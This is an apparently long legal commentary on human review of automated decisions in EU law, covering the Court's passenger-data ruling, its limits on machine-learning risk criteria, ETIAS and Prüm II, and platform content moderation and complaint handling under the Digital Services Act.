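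The Court held that the receiving authorities must take the review into account and, "where applicable", prefer the reviewer's result to the automated one. They will seldom have to apply this rule, because a match that the reviewer rejects should never reach them. The rule could matter when the software links a passenger to two alerts and the reviewer confirms only one. Even when the reviewer confirms a match, the authority need not act on it, since it must itself make sure that both the processing and the review were lawful.

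The unit has to document the review along with the automated processing, so that others can check it later. Its data protection officer must have access to the criteria and databases, and the national supervisory authority may inspect them. In 2020 the Commission found that three states' laws did not require the logs to contain all the necessary information, and that one state had not obliged its unit to show the logs to the supervisory authority.

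During the administrative procedure, the authorities may keep the exact criteria from the traveller, but she must be able to understand enough about how the criteria and the programs work to decide whether to go to court. The same applies to the criteria for the manual review. If she sues, the court must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence. She must be able to examine them too, unless state security is at risk. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* suggests that the Court has in effect introduced a duty to notify people of matches. This reading may be too broad for passengers whose match the unit rejects, because the Court addressed this duty to the authorities that receive confirmed matches.

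### How much machine learning the Court ruled out

The Directive allows the units to test bookings against "pre-determined" criteria. In paragraph 194, the Court held that this word rules out artificial intelligence in "self-learning systems ('machine learning')" that can change the assessment process, in particular the criteria and their weighting, without human intervention or review.

Paragraph 195 adds that, because such technology is opaque, it might be impossible to understand why a program reported a match, and individual review could then become redundant. The passenger might also lose an effective remedy, since she could not show that the result was discriminatory.

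The scope of the bar is open to dispute. Patrick Breyer's *Court ruling on passenger data*, a statement the politician issued on the day of the judgment, treats it as a ban on using "black box" machine learning to assign risk values to passengers. On a narrower reading, the Court excluded only systems that keep changing while in use. Under that reading, developers could train a model on old bookings, fix its weights, test it and put it into service. No weight would change without human review, so a government could argue that the criteria were pre-determined.

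This argument is compatible with paragraph 194, but paragraph 195 makes it hard to accept for every model. A large neural network with fixed weights is as hard for a reviewer to understand as one that updates itself every night. By contrast, machine learning might find that couriers often combine a certain route, a late booking and a one-night stay. If an analyst examines this pattern and writes it as an ordinary rule, the system is neither opaque nor self-modifying. The Court seems to have excluded both systems that rewrite their own criteria unsupervised and systems whose matches a reviewer cannot explain.

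The Court wrote that understanding a match "might be impossible", so a government could still try to show that it can explain its own model's output. Software that produces a plausible explanation for each match might not be enough, because the explanation may not describe how the model reached its result.

### Why most matches are wrong

According to the Court, at least five out of six people whom the software identified in 2018 and 2019 turned out after individual review to be incorrect matches. At that rate, 600 matches would yield 500 errors and 100 matches that stand. The Commission's percentages show what this means for a million passengers:

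| Per million passengers | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches found by software | 2,500 | 5,900 |
| Matches left after review | 400 | 1,100 |
| Matches rejected | 2,100 (84%) | 4,800 (81%) |

Five out of six is about 83 per cent, so the Court's figure fits 2018 and slightly overstates the share for 2019.

Even accurate software can produce such results when it searches for very few people among very many. If 1,000 of a million passengers are genuine targets, a system that finds 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags only 0.45 per cent of everyone else will report 900 targets and about 4,500 innocent passengers. Five out of six matches will then be wrong.

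In general, let *p* be the proportion of targets among all passengers, *s* the proportion of targets that the system flags, and *f* the proportion of other passengers that it flags by mistake. The proportion of matches that are correct is then:

*s* × *p* / (*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

When *p* is tiny, even a small *f* makes most matches wrong. If there were only 100 targets among the million, the same system would find 90 of them but still flag about 4,500 innocent people, so 98 per cent of its matches would be wrong. With 1,000 targets, the designers would have to cut the false-match rate by four-fifths, to 0.09 per cent, to make even half of the matches correct.

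Suppose the reviewers also make mistakes, rejecting 95 per cent of the false matches and keeping 95 per cent of the true ones. They would pass on 855 targets and 225 innocent people, a total of 1,080, which is close to the Commission's figure for 2019. About a fifth of the confirmed matches would still be wrong, and the reviewers would have let 45 targets go. The targets in this example are invented, but it shows that we cannot work out how accurate the reviewers are from the published percentages.

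The Court treated every rejected match as incorrect, but the Commission's data only partly support this. Some countries tell their units not to forward matches for offences outside the Directive, so a reviewer may reject a match that identified the right person. The Commission also warned that national statistics were not fully standardised. In some member states, the authorities give the units little feedback on what happened to the people whose matches they forwarded, which makes it hard for reviewers to learn from their mistakes.

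The figures suggest that the reviewers, unlike the banks in SCHUFA, do not simply follow the software. Automation bias may still affect the matches they keep, and constant false alarms could make them too quick to dismiss a genuine match.

The Commission saw the low percentages as evidence that the system is well targeted and spares the vast majority of travellers. The EDPB responded in a letter that the review's few success stories had to be seen against the mass of data that the authorities process. Both descriptions fit the numbers. At the 2019 rates, 100 million passengers would produce 590,000 matches, and in 480,000 of these cases an official would check someone's travel plans and find no reason to pass them on.

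### When the reviewer discriminates

The Court expects the reviewer to catch discrimination by the software. *The grand gala of PNR litigations*, another commentary on the case, explains that automated processing can turn assumptions about personal characteristics and risk into fixed rules, and that its opacity makes those rules harder to challenge. But reviewers can hold the same assumptions, and critics of the judgment think the Court examined the risks of discrimination too lightly.

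The software may not use ethnic origin or religion, and the units are supposed to delete such data if an airline sends them. The reviewer still sees a name, a nationality and an itinerary, and can draw conclusions from them. Suppose 200 of 600 matches concern travellers with Arabic names. If reviewers confirm a quarter of those and an eighth of the other 400, they pass on 50 people from each group. The total is still 100, so the overall rejection rate looks normal. But a matched traveller with an Arabic name is twice as likely to have her match confirmed, even if the software treated both groups equally.

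This bias could then feed back into the software. The Court requires the units to review their criteria regularly in the light of experience to reduce false matches. If analysts count confirmed matches as successes, they will favour criteria that select the kind of people whose matches reviewers tend to confirm.

Uniform review criteria should limit the problem, and auditors can examine the documentation of each review. They could compare confirmation rates by nationality, which the records may contain. Differences by ethnicity or religion are harder to test for because the Directive prohibits processing data that reveal them. This ban reduces the information a unit could use to discriminate, but it also makes it harder for the unit to check whether it does.

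At the time of the Commission's review, all the participating states had introduced the duty to check matches manually. But four had not correctly transposed the ban on discriminatory criteria, and five had left out the rule that the authorities' final decisions must not discriminate.

### Manual checks in ETIAS and Prüm II

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will require visitors who need no visa, such as British and American tourists, to get authorisation before they travel. Software will compare their applications with security databases, a watchlist and a set of risk indicators. If it finds no match, it will grant the authorisation automatically. If it finds one, staff at a central unit run by Frontex, the EU's border agency, will check whether the data belong to the applicant. If they confirm the match or are still unsure, an official in a member state will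 assess the application and decide whether to approve it.

ETIAS therefore automates only the favourable decision. The ETIAS Regulation (2018/1240) expressly forbids national units from making automatic decisions based on a match with the risk indicators and requires them to assess the risk in each case individually. An ETIAS reviewer has more power than a reviewer in a passenger information unit, because the official who examines the match can also refuse the authorisation.

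None of these checks is in use yet. In August, Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) reported that ETIAS had been delayed indefinitely. Corry (2026), in *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites*, links the delay to the Entry/Exit System, the EU's register of border crossings by non-EU visitors. ETIAS still had no launch date in mid-October, and Rowland (2026), in *ETIAS*, considered a start in 2026 unlikely.

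The Prüm II Regulation (2024/982) covers searches between national police databases. It adds face images to the DNA profiles, fingerprints and vehicle data that countries already exchanged. An investigator submits a photograph, and another country's system returns a list of likely candidates. The investigator's country must review the list, and a qualified member of staff must confirm a match before the other country sends the person's name and other basic details.

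The face searches can begin only once the Commission sets a date for the central router that will carry them, and countries are still building the databases. *Moldova plans national facial image database for police searches, European data exchange* (Singal, September 2026) describes a proposal by Moldova, an EU candidate country, for a national face registry with human review of the results.

The Prüm II reviewer decides only whether two pictures show the same face, which is a narrower task than checking a flight booking for signs of suspicious behaviour. But the software has already selected the people who look most like the suspect. If the suspect isn't in the database, the list may consist entirely of innocent lookalikes, and the reviewer has to be willing to reject them all.

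## Automated content moderation: what platforms may automate and must disclose

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) does not require a person to take part in a platform's first decision about a post, whereas a passenger information unit may not pass on a match until a member of staff has reviewed it. The Act requires human involvement later, when a user complains, and relies on disclosure until then. The AI Act does not require human review of the first decision either, since moderation is not one of its high-risk uses. A separate regulation on terrorist content is stricter. When an authority has found that a service is exposed to such content and the service responds with automated tools, the service must provide safeguards, in particular human oversight and verification.

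The usual justification for automating moderation is the volume of content. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) estimates that, with the staffing Twitter reported, its moderators could have reviewed a share of hateful tweets ranging from about 1 per cent in Spanish to 25 per cent in German. Having people review 80 per cent of hateful tweets in eight languages would have cost about 16.6 per cent of the company's annual revenue. That estimate assumes three reviewers for each tweet, so using one should cost about a third as much, which is expensive but not obviously impossible. It also assumes that each reviewer handles 100 tweets an hour, or one every 36 seconds, and a reviewer working at that speed may do little more than confirm what the software has flagged.

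### One removed video

Suppose a man in Malta films a fight outside a bar and uploads the clip, with commentary in Maltese, to warn his neighbours. Software classifies it as violent content and removes it within seconds.

The clip is probably legal. Under recital 12, an eyewitness video of a crime is not illegal content merely because it depicts an illegal act. But platforms may also enforce their own terms and conditions. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), 99 per cent of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced these terms.

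A platform's disclosure duties begin before a user uploads anything. Article 14 requires its terms to describe, in plain language, the tools it uses for moderation, "including algorithmic decision-making and human review". The article does not expressly require the platform to specify which posts it leaves to software. Such a description can be too general for a user to tell what would happen to a particular video. X's *DSA Transparency Report*, for example, states that human reviewers check what the models flag, or that the system acts on it automatically "in some cases", depending on how accurate the model has been in the past.

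Article 14(4) comes closer to limiting automation itself. It requires platforms to enforce their terms diligently, objectively and proportionately, with due regard to users' fundamental rights, including freedom of expression. If a platform's software cannot tell whether a video in Maltese warns about violence or celebrates it, the platform will struggle to show that it acted diligently. It could have a Maltese speaker check such videos, but it could also improve the model or put a warning screen over them.

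The removal might instead begin with a notice from one of the men in the fight, reporting the clip as illegal. Article 16(6) would require the platform to decide on the notice in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner". If the platform used automated means to process the notice or decide on it, it would have to tell him so when informing him of the outcome. Some platforms choose to do more. Snapchat reports that people review every notice from "trusted flaggers", organisations with recognised expertise whose notices take priority.

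The liability rules give platforms an incentive to remove content. A notice that makes the illegality clear without detailed legal examination gives the platform actual knowledge of it, and the platform then risks liability if it does not act quickly. Software that removed everything anyone reported would avoid that risk, but it is unlikely to count as diligent. Platforms can also fail at an earlier stage, by making notices hard to submit. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram lacked simple mechanisms for reporting illegal content (EU Reporter, 2025).

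Article 17 requires the platform to give the man a statement of reasons for removing the video. This duty applies from the date of the removal at the latest. It also applies if the platform makes a post less visible, stops payments or suspends an account. It does not apply to spam ("deceptive high-volume commercial content" in the Act) or where the platform has no contact details for the user.

The statement must set out the facts behind the decision, the rule the video broke and the ways to challenge the decision. Under Article 17(3)(c), it must also disclose, where applicable, any use of automated means to take the decision, including whether such means detected the video. Detection and removal can be automated separately, since software may find a video that a person then removes, or remove one that a neighbour reported.

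The man learns from this that software was involved but little about how well it worked. The article does not expressly require the platform to give him the model's confidence score or its error rate for Maltese. It also does not specify how to describe a removal that an employee approved with one click. The duty to explain *why* the video broke the rule is more demanding. A classifier may produce only a label and a score, so the platform has to turn these into reasons he can dispute.

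### What platforms must report

Article 15 also requires providers to publish a report on their moderation as a whole at least once a year. The report must include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated tools, and describe the safeguards applied to them and the training given to moderators. Micro and small enterprises are exempt unless they run a very large platform.

Under Article 42, very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also report every six months, give the qualifications and languages of their moderators, and break down the accuracy figures by official EU language. Online platforms other than small ones must send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public database run by the Commission. *Trading nuance for scale?* (2025) calls this system "automated transparency" because the uploads are automatic.

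Platforms used to choose their own format for transparency reports. A common template has applied since July 2025, and the first reports to use it appeared in February 2026. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) explains that the reports and the database now share the same categories, so anyone can check one against the other.

### How much moderation is automated

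In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* held 3.8 billion statements from the previous 180 days, filed by 367 platforms. According to the database, 43 per cent of decisions were fully automated. This figure reflects decisions about shopping more than decisions about speech because, as Maynard points out in *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions*, Google Shopping files the large majority of all statements, almost all of them about product listings.

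Figures for single platforms are more useful but contradict each other. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) checks 630 million statements that eight social networks filed for the second half of 2025 against the first harmonised reports. TikTok marked 91 per cent of its statements as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none, although their owner, Meta, reported extensive automated moderation. X marked nearly all of its decisions as involving no automation, yet most of X's decisions took effect on the day the content appeared, which the researchers found implausible for purely manual work.

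Part of the problem is that platforms interpret "solely", "partially" and "non-automated" differently, as Trujillo and colleagues found. For example, if a moderator removes one image and software then removes 10,000 copies of it, one platform could count 10,000 automated decisions and another none. The researchers want the Commission to define the terms more precisely.

Many decisions are also missing from the database. X reported 20.9 million actions that it took on its own initiative under its own rules, but filed no statements for them. YouTube reported about 30 million such actions on users' content and filed 170,000 statements. The exemption for spam may explain part of the gap, but the published figures do not show how much.

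For TikTok, at least, both sources report that software makes most moderation decisions. Social Media Today reports that the company removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1 per cent of them automatically and without human review.

### What the error rates measure

The harmonised reports contain three measures of automated moderation. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that broke the rules. *Recall* is the share of all rule-breaking items that the software caught. *Accuracy* is the share of all items, flagged or passed, that the software judged correctly.

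These are the overall figures for five platforms in the second half of 2025. The last column is calculated from the other three.

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of rule-breaking items among those tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | Under 1% |
| YouTube (users' content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
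| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Over 100%, which is impossible |

Facebook's accuracy of 100 per cent is compatible with its recall of 52 per cent if violations are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a million posts break the rules. Software with Facebook's recall and precision would catch 520 of them, miss 480 and wrongly flag about 22 posts that break no rules. With roughly 500 mistakes, its accuracy would be 99.95 per cent, which rounds to 100, compared with 99.9 per cent for software that flagged nothing.

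The same reasoning gives the last column. If *A* is accuracy, *P* precision, *R* recall and *v* the share of tested items that broke the rules, then:

1 − *A* = *v* × ((1 − *R*) + *R* × (1 − *P*) / *P*)

The left side is the overall share of mistakes. On the right, the first term covers missed violations and the second covers wrongful flags.

The results suggest that the platforms tested their software on very different material. Facebook's figures are consistent with testing on a sample of everything people post. TikTok's are consistent with testing almost entirely on violations, possibly because the company mostly tested items its systems had already flagged. Snapchat's three figures cannot all describe the same set of decisions, perhaps because the company averaged each over different groups. Ranking the platforms by accuracy would therefore be meaningless. YouTube's recall, taken literally,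 means that its software missed 998 of every 1,000 violations in users' content, while the company reported a recall of 99.96 per cent for advertisements.

The man in Malta would care most about precision, because his complaint is that the software wrongly flagged his video. Even high precision leaves many people in his position. If TikTok's rate of 97.6 per cent still held, about 2.3 million of its automated removals in the first half of 2026 were mistakes.

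The figures also depend on who decides what counts as a mistake. X's report in the older format measured errors by the number of appeals and successful appeals, so it did not count wrongful removals that nobody challenged. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* put the global precision of its removals that quarter at more than 90 per cent on Facebook and more than 87 per cent on Instagram. Meta's EU figures for automated moderation were 96 and 97 per cent. The two sets cover different regions and periods, so both could be right, but someone who saw only the EU figures would expect fewer mistakes.

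The man cannot learn from any of this how well the software handles Maltese. Only Facebook and Instagram gave results for all 24 official EU languages. TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat reported by country instead, and a figure for Malta combines Maltese with English and any other language people use there.

### Moderators and their languages

X's older report listed 1,275 moderators worldwide by primary language, including 1,117 for English, 69 for German, 67 for French, 15 for Spanish and one for Italian. A second list, of people who could also work in another language, added 41 for Spanish and two for Italian. Twelve of the EU's 24 official languages, including Dutch, Romanian, Swedish and Maltese, were on neither list. About a third of the moderators had been in their current role for less than a year.

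In early 2024, TikTok had six moderators for Estonian, eight for Croatian, who also covered Serbian, and none dedicated to Maltese or Irish (Euronews, 2024). Its total for the EU fell by 41 per cent, from 6,354 moderators then to 3,738 in the first half of 2026. Meta's EU moderation staff fell from about 7,700 to about 5,900 between its two reports in 2026, according to Social Media Today. These cuts do not prove that moderation has become worse, because platforms with good software may need fewer moderators. The error rates cannot show whether it has become worse either, because the common reporting format goes back only to July 2025.

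The harmonised reports have not made the language figures much easier to compare. Meta reported all its moderators as proficient in English, and some of those who work in Spanish or Portuguese handle content from outside the EU. YouTube listed 6,024 "language-agnostic" moderators without explaining what they do. Even a precise headcount would not show how many posts each person reviews, how long they spend on each or how often they overrule the software. Under the data protection authorities' guidelines on Article 22 GDPR, whether human involvement is meaningful depends on this kind of detail.

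### Whether Article 22 GDPR applies to moderation

There is a good argument that Article 22 GDPR covers content moderation, and if it does, a platform needs more than disclosure before it can remove a post automatically. A post linked to an account is personal data, and software that scans and removes the post processes that data. The removal is a decision, especially on the broad reading of that word in SCHUFA. It also has a legal effect, because the platform is enforcing its contract with the user.

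On this argument, the Digital Services Act authorises automated moderation for the purposes of Article 22 of the GDPR, because it was written on the assumption that platforms will moderate with software. Its statements of reasons and complaint procedures serve as the "suitable measures" that protect users. Platforms may therefore automate first decisions without offering human review of every one.

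The claim about legal effects is doubtful for minor decisions. If every step in enforcing a contract counted as a legal effect, Article 22 would cover the automatic deletion of a rude comment, although the authorities' guidelines exclude trivial effects. Suspending an account on which someone earns a living is much more serious and resembles the deactivation of drivers' accounts in the Amsterdam cases. Removing a single video probably falls between the two, and its effect depends on how much the video mattered to the person who posted it.

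The argument also depends on a clearer authorisation than the Digital Services Act gives. Recital 71 of the GDPR refers to decisions that the law "expressly" authorises. The Act sets out what platforms must disclose when they use automated means, which implies that they may use them but does not expressly permit it. The strongest textual support for an authorisation is the rule that platforms may not decide complaints by automated means alone, which would make little sense if they could not decide anything else that way.

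A platform that relies on the Digital Services Act for this purpose is still applying the GDPR, because Article 22 of the GDPR itself refers to authorisation by other laws. This is consistent with recital 10 of the Act, which leaves the protection of personal data to be "governed solely" by data protection law.

Sensitive data are a more serious problem, because posts can reveal a person's religion, health or political opinions. Without the user's explicit consent, the platform would need a law that serves a substantial public interest. It might meet that test when removing illegal hate speech, but less easily when enforcing its own rule against political posts.

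Platforms could instead rely on the contract exception, but they would then have to provide human intervention when a user requests it. A network with millions of posts a day can show that automation is necessary, and the Digital Omnibus would make this even easier to show.

A forum with a few hundred posts a day has a weaker case under both exceptions. It has to send statements of reasons, but the Act exempts small enterprises from running a complaint system, so it lacks some of the safeguards that are supposed to make the authorisation "suitable". It also has too few posts to argue that only software can handle them. Its simplest way to comply would be to have someone look at each case before suspending an account, which is little work at that volume.

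## Complaints about moderation: how much human review is required

If the man in Malta thinks the platform was wrong to remove his video of the fight, he can ask it to reconsider under Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, which sets out how platforms must handle such complaints. Lawyers disagree about whether a person has to look at his particular case.

### Who may complain and what the platform must do

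Users can complain about the kinds of restriction for which the platform must give a statement of reasons, such as removing a post or suspending an account. People who report content can also complain if the platform rejects their notice, so one of the men in the fight could use Article 20 if the video stayed online. *Fair Moderation Process* (Husovec, 2024) explains that the right does not cover milder measures such as warning labels. If the platform removed the video because a public authority ordered it to, the man would normally have to challenge the order itself.

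The man has at least six months to complain, starting on the day the platform informs him of its decision. Complaints are free and made online. Husovec infers that the platform must keep a copy of the video during this time, because it could not restore the video otherwise. The man can complain even if the platform never sent him a statement of reasons, in which case the six months have presumably not begun.

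The platform must handle the complaint in a "timely, non-discriminatory, diligent and non-arbitrary manner", but the Act sets no deadline in days. If the complaint gives sufficient grounds to conclude that the video was neither illegal nor against the platform's terms, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. In either case, it must send him a reasoned decision and tell him what other means of redress he has.

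Paragraph 6 requires the platform to decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and forbids it to leave the decisions to software alone.

Article 20 of the Digital Services Act does not apply to companies with fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million, unless they run a very large platform. It also does not apply to hosting services that do not publish their users' content, such as private cloud storage.

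### A person for each complaint, or for the system

In *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024), Griffin and Stallman argue that a person need not examine every complaint. They rely on paragraph 6, which requires only "supervision", and on recital 58, under which complaint-handling *systems* must be "subject to human review where automated means are used". On their reading, qualified staff could supervise the software that decides complaints without opening the file on the Maltese video.

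Under this proposal, policy experts would review statistically representative samples of decisions and use the results to improve the software. The software would have to show them what triggered a flag so that they could give feedback on, for example, how news about terrorism differs from recruitment propaganda. Users who lose an entire account should be able to communicate with a person who can deal with their case, with narrow exceptions such as spam and duplicate accounts.

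Paragraph 6 is hard to reconcile with this proposal. It applies to "the decisions, referred to in paragraph 5", and paragraph 5 concerns the reasoned decision a platform sends to a complainant about particular content. If software alone rejects the complaint about the Maltese video, that decision is based solely on automated means, even if an expert reviews a sample of other complaints a month later. The systemic reading gives effect to the word "supervision" but almost none to the ban on solely automated decisions.

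The drafting history supports the same reading. The Commission's 2020 proposal contained only the ban on solely automated decisions. The final text kept that ban and added supervision by qualified staff, so the legislators can hardly have intended supervision to replace it.

Griffin and Stallman are right about the grammar of recital 58, but paragraph 6 takes priority over it. The two also don't really conflict, because a complaint system in which a person reviews every case is itself subject to human review.

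The legislators could have required qualified staff to decide every complaint themselves, but they wrote "supervision" instead. This may mean that ordinary moderators can decide, with help from software, as long as better-qualified colleagues supervise them. Husovec writes that humans must oversee the reasoned decisions and that the minimum is a proper response to the complainant's objections. Husovec's standard doesn't specify who has to write the response, but the response must address what the particular user wrote.

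The text therefore supports the view that a person must be involved in each decision, but it does not specify how much that person has to do. If 10,000 people complain about the removal of the same image and raise the same objection, a reviewer could arguably decide the point once and let software apply the answer. A user who explains that she posted the image to condemn it would need a separate decision.

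### What complaint review is supposed to achieve

Griffin and Stallman's argument from purpose is stronger. They doubt that a hurried glance by an overworked moderator improves the system or gives users comprehensible reasons, the two aims they consider most important. Moderators often work to strict quotas and, because of automation bias, tend to defer to the software. Adding millions of complaints to their workload could produce more rubber-stamping. The Act also has almost no rules on these workers' pay or conditions, which would be odd if the legislators had meant to rely on a huge workforce of reviewers.

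Sampling is a good way to find faults in a system. Suppose software rejects 50,000 complaints in one language and is wrong in 20 per cent of those cases. A random sample of 400 rejections would let experts estimate the error rate to within about four percentage points, and they could then correct the software. But they would find only about 80 of the 10,000 users whose complaints the software wrongly rejected. The duty to reverse applies to every complaint that contains sufficient grounds, but the other users would get their posts back only if the platform reopened the old cases.

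A complaint also adds information that the software lacked when it removed the content. The man in Malta can explain that he was warning his neighbours. Paragraph 6 would not allow the platform to leave the decision to a language model, even though a good one might weigh that explanation better than a moderator who cannot read Maltese.

A platform could have a person take part in handling every complaint and also have experts study samples. Even if Griffin and Stallman misread paragraph 6, their proposals for the experts would be useful. The obvious objection to doing both is cost.

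### How many reviewers TikTok would need

Griffin and Stallman consider individual review impractical. They cite YouTube's removal of 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments in three months, and quote the legal scholar Evelyn Douek's view that reviewing even just the removals users appeal would overload any practical workforce. Platforms have since published their complaint numbers, so this claim can be tested.

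TikTok reported 15.4 million complaints for the second half of 2025, according to Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, which compiles the figures from the platforms' harmonised reports. A platform that receives *N* complaints in six months needs *N* × *t* / (60 × *h*) reviewers, where *t* is the minutes a reviewer spends on each complaint and *h* is the hours a full-time reviewer works in that period. The table assumes that *h* is 800, and its last column compares the result with the 3,738 moderators TikTok reported for the EU in the first half of 2026.

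| Time per complaint | Hours in six months | Full-time reviewers | Share of TikTok's EU moderators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 seconds | 154,000 | 193 | 5% |
| 2 minutes | 514,000 | 642 | 17% |
| 5 minutes | 1,284,000 | 1,605 | 43% |
| 10 minutes | 2,569,000 | 3,211 | 86% |

If each complaint took two minutes, TikTok could have a person look at every one by assigning about a sixth of its moderators to the work or hiring a few hundred more. That would be expensive but clearly possible. If each took ten minutes, complaints would occupy nearly all of its moderators, and Douek's point would be much more convincing. Two minutes may be enough for a 20-second clip and a one-line objection, but not for an account ban based on a year of posts.

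These are minimum numbers, because complaints don't arrive evenly across languages and hours of the day, and people may complain more if they expect a person to read their complaints. The task is much easier for smaller services such as Snapchat, which reported about 131,000 complaints for the same period. Fourteen full-time reviewers could spend five minutes on each.

TikTok could save work by letting software grant complaints and having people check only the rejections, much as ETIAS will automate only favourable decisions on travel applications. TikTok reversed 46.2 per cent of the decisions that users complained about. If software could identify those cases, people would have to examine only the other 8.3 million, which would take about 345 reviewers at two minutes per decision. But paragraph 6 makes no exception for decisions in the complainant's favour. This is sensible because, when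 someone complains that a video is still online, granting the complaint means removing another user's video.

### Copyright and terrorist content

Some other EU rules on online content have firmer wording on human review. Under Article 17 of the 2019 Copyright Directive, large sharing services such as YouTube are liable for infringing uploads unless they have a licence or make best efforts to keep out works that rightholders have identified, which in practice often means filtering. Paragraph 9 requires a complaint mechanism for users, and decisions to block or remove their uploads "shall be subject to human review".

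Poland asked the Court of Justice to annul the filtering obligations because of their effect on freedom of expression. The Court dismissed the challenge in April 2022, in case C-401/19, partly because of the safeguards in paragraph 9. It held that a filter must be able to distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful content, and that complaints with human review give additional protection when a service blocks something lawful. Human review helps to justify the filtering, as the manual check helps to justify the mass processing of passenger data. However, the Court did not describe the copyright reviewer's task in nearly as much detail as the passenger data reviewer's.

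Which rule applies depends on why the platform takes the video down. If it blocks the Maltese clip because a song was playing in the bar, the national law implementing the Copyright Directive must provide for human review. If it removes the clip as violent content, the man has to rely on paragraph 6.

The 2021 regulation on terrorist content (2021/784) involves people earlier, since Article 5(3) requires exposed services to keep their automated tools accurate, "in particular through human oversight and verification". The legislators evidently distinguished between "oversight", which suggests watching how a tool performs, and "verification", which suggests checking what it has found. The regulation's own complaint procedure requires the service to report the outcome within two weeks but does not mention human review.

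Griffin and Stallman could draw some support from this contrast, because by 2022 the EU had already used "subject to human review" and "verification" for other content decisions, yet it chose the looser word "supervision" for Article 20. But Article 20 expressly bans solely automated decisions, which Article 17(9) of the Copyright Directive does not. Article 20 also covers a wider range of disputes, including rejected notices, reduced visibility and lost payments, and one strict formula might not suit them all. The contrast suggests that platforms have more freedom in how they involve humans under the Digital Services Act, but not that they can leave them out of individual cases.

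### The Commission's case against Meta

The Commission has acted on complaint handling, but so far not on who decides the complaints. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025), it announced its provisional view that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the appeal process did not appear to let users explain their position or provide evidence.

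Giving users nowhere to explain their complaint is a serious defect even if a person reads every appeal. Without that explanation, the reviewer has the same post that the software assessed and can do little more than repeat the assessment. Article 20 also requires platforms to make it easy to submit "adequately substantiated complaints", which is hardly possible if users have nowhere to give their reasons.

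Meta disputed that it had broken the rules but offered changes, which the Commission made legally binding on 30 November 2026 (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Meta has four months to carry them out. Users who appeal will be able to explain their case in a text box and attach up to three files (The Brussels Times, *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures*, 2026). By settling, Meta avoids a possible fine of up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue (Stanciuc, *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting*, 2026).

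The Commission said that closing this part of the case was not a finding that Meta now complies, and that it could open new proceedings (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*). In early December, the Commission had no other case open on Meta's moderation or complaint handling. The same article quotes Martha Dimitratou, founder of the campaign group Repro Uncensored, who wants Meta to explain who will examine the new evidence and what part automation will play. Her group documented more than 700 reports of restrictions across Europe in 2026, over 360 of them in EU countries.

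The question of how much human review is required matters more now because Meta is automating more of its content moderation. In March 2026, Meta announced that it would use more advanced AI systems to enforce its content rules over the next few years. The Next Web (2026) reported in July that AI would also handle appeals, and that the company had since laid off thousands of staff, some of whom did that work. More than 60,000 users signed a petition for human review of appeals.

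Meta gives a different account of the most serious cases. Its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* describes "making the final decision on appeals of account disablement" as a job for its expert teams. If people on those teams decide every such appeal, Meta meets even the strict reading of paragraph 6 for account bans. The description does not mention people deciding appeals over single posts. Meta's practice for those appeals might satisfy Griffin and Stallman's reading but breach the stricter one.

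Some users' experiences are difficult to reconcile with what Meta says. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Metas Willkür unterworfen*, describes a Berlin journalist who followed a link to appeal against the loss of his Facebook account. He received a message saying that Meta was checking his documents, although he had not submitted any. The founder of an arts platform in Hamburg bought subscriptions sold with a promise of human support, reached a person once, and still lost the account. Ströbele Romero asked Meta whether it guaranteed human oversight of appeals, but Meta did not answer that question.

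These cases do not show how Meta handles appeals in general, since people whose appeals went smoothly rarely contact journalists. *'Dysfunctional' appeals and failures of algorithmic justice* (Are, 2025) studied users who had lost content or accounts on Instagram and TikTok and also found gaps that could allow discrimination, but that research too concerns users' perceptions. The Commission is better placed to find out, because it can demand internal records from very large platforms. It could ask what share of appeals human reviewers opened, how long they spent on them and how often the result differed from the software's recommendation.

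### How often platforms reverse their decisions

Very large platforms that disclosed outcomes for the second half of 2025 decided 45.3 million complaints and reversed their original decision, wholly or partly, in 39.1 per cent of them, as Maynard calculates. The rates vary enormously:

| Service | Complaints | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
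| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 515,000 | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 427,000 | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 131,000 | 11.8% |

Google Search reported another 17.8 million complaints without disclosing how any of them ended.

Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing to an error rate that platforms calculate for themselves. Users complain mainly when they think they have a case, so the rate doesn't measure how often moderation as a whole is wrong. A high rate also doesn't prove that people reviewed the complaints, because a platform could run a second, more thorough model on each one and reverse the decision whenever the two models disagreed.

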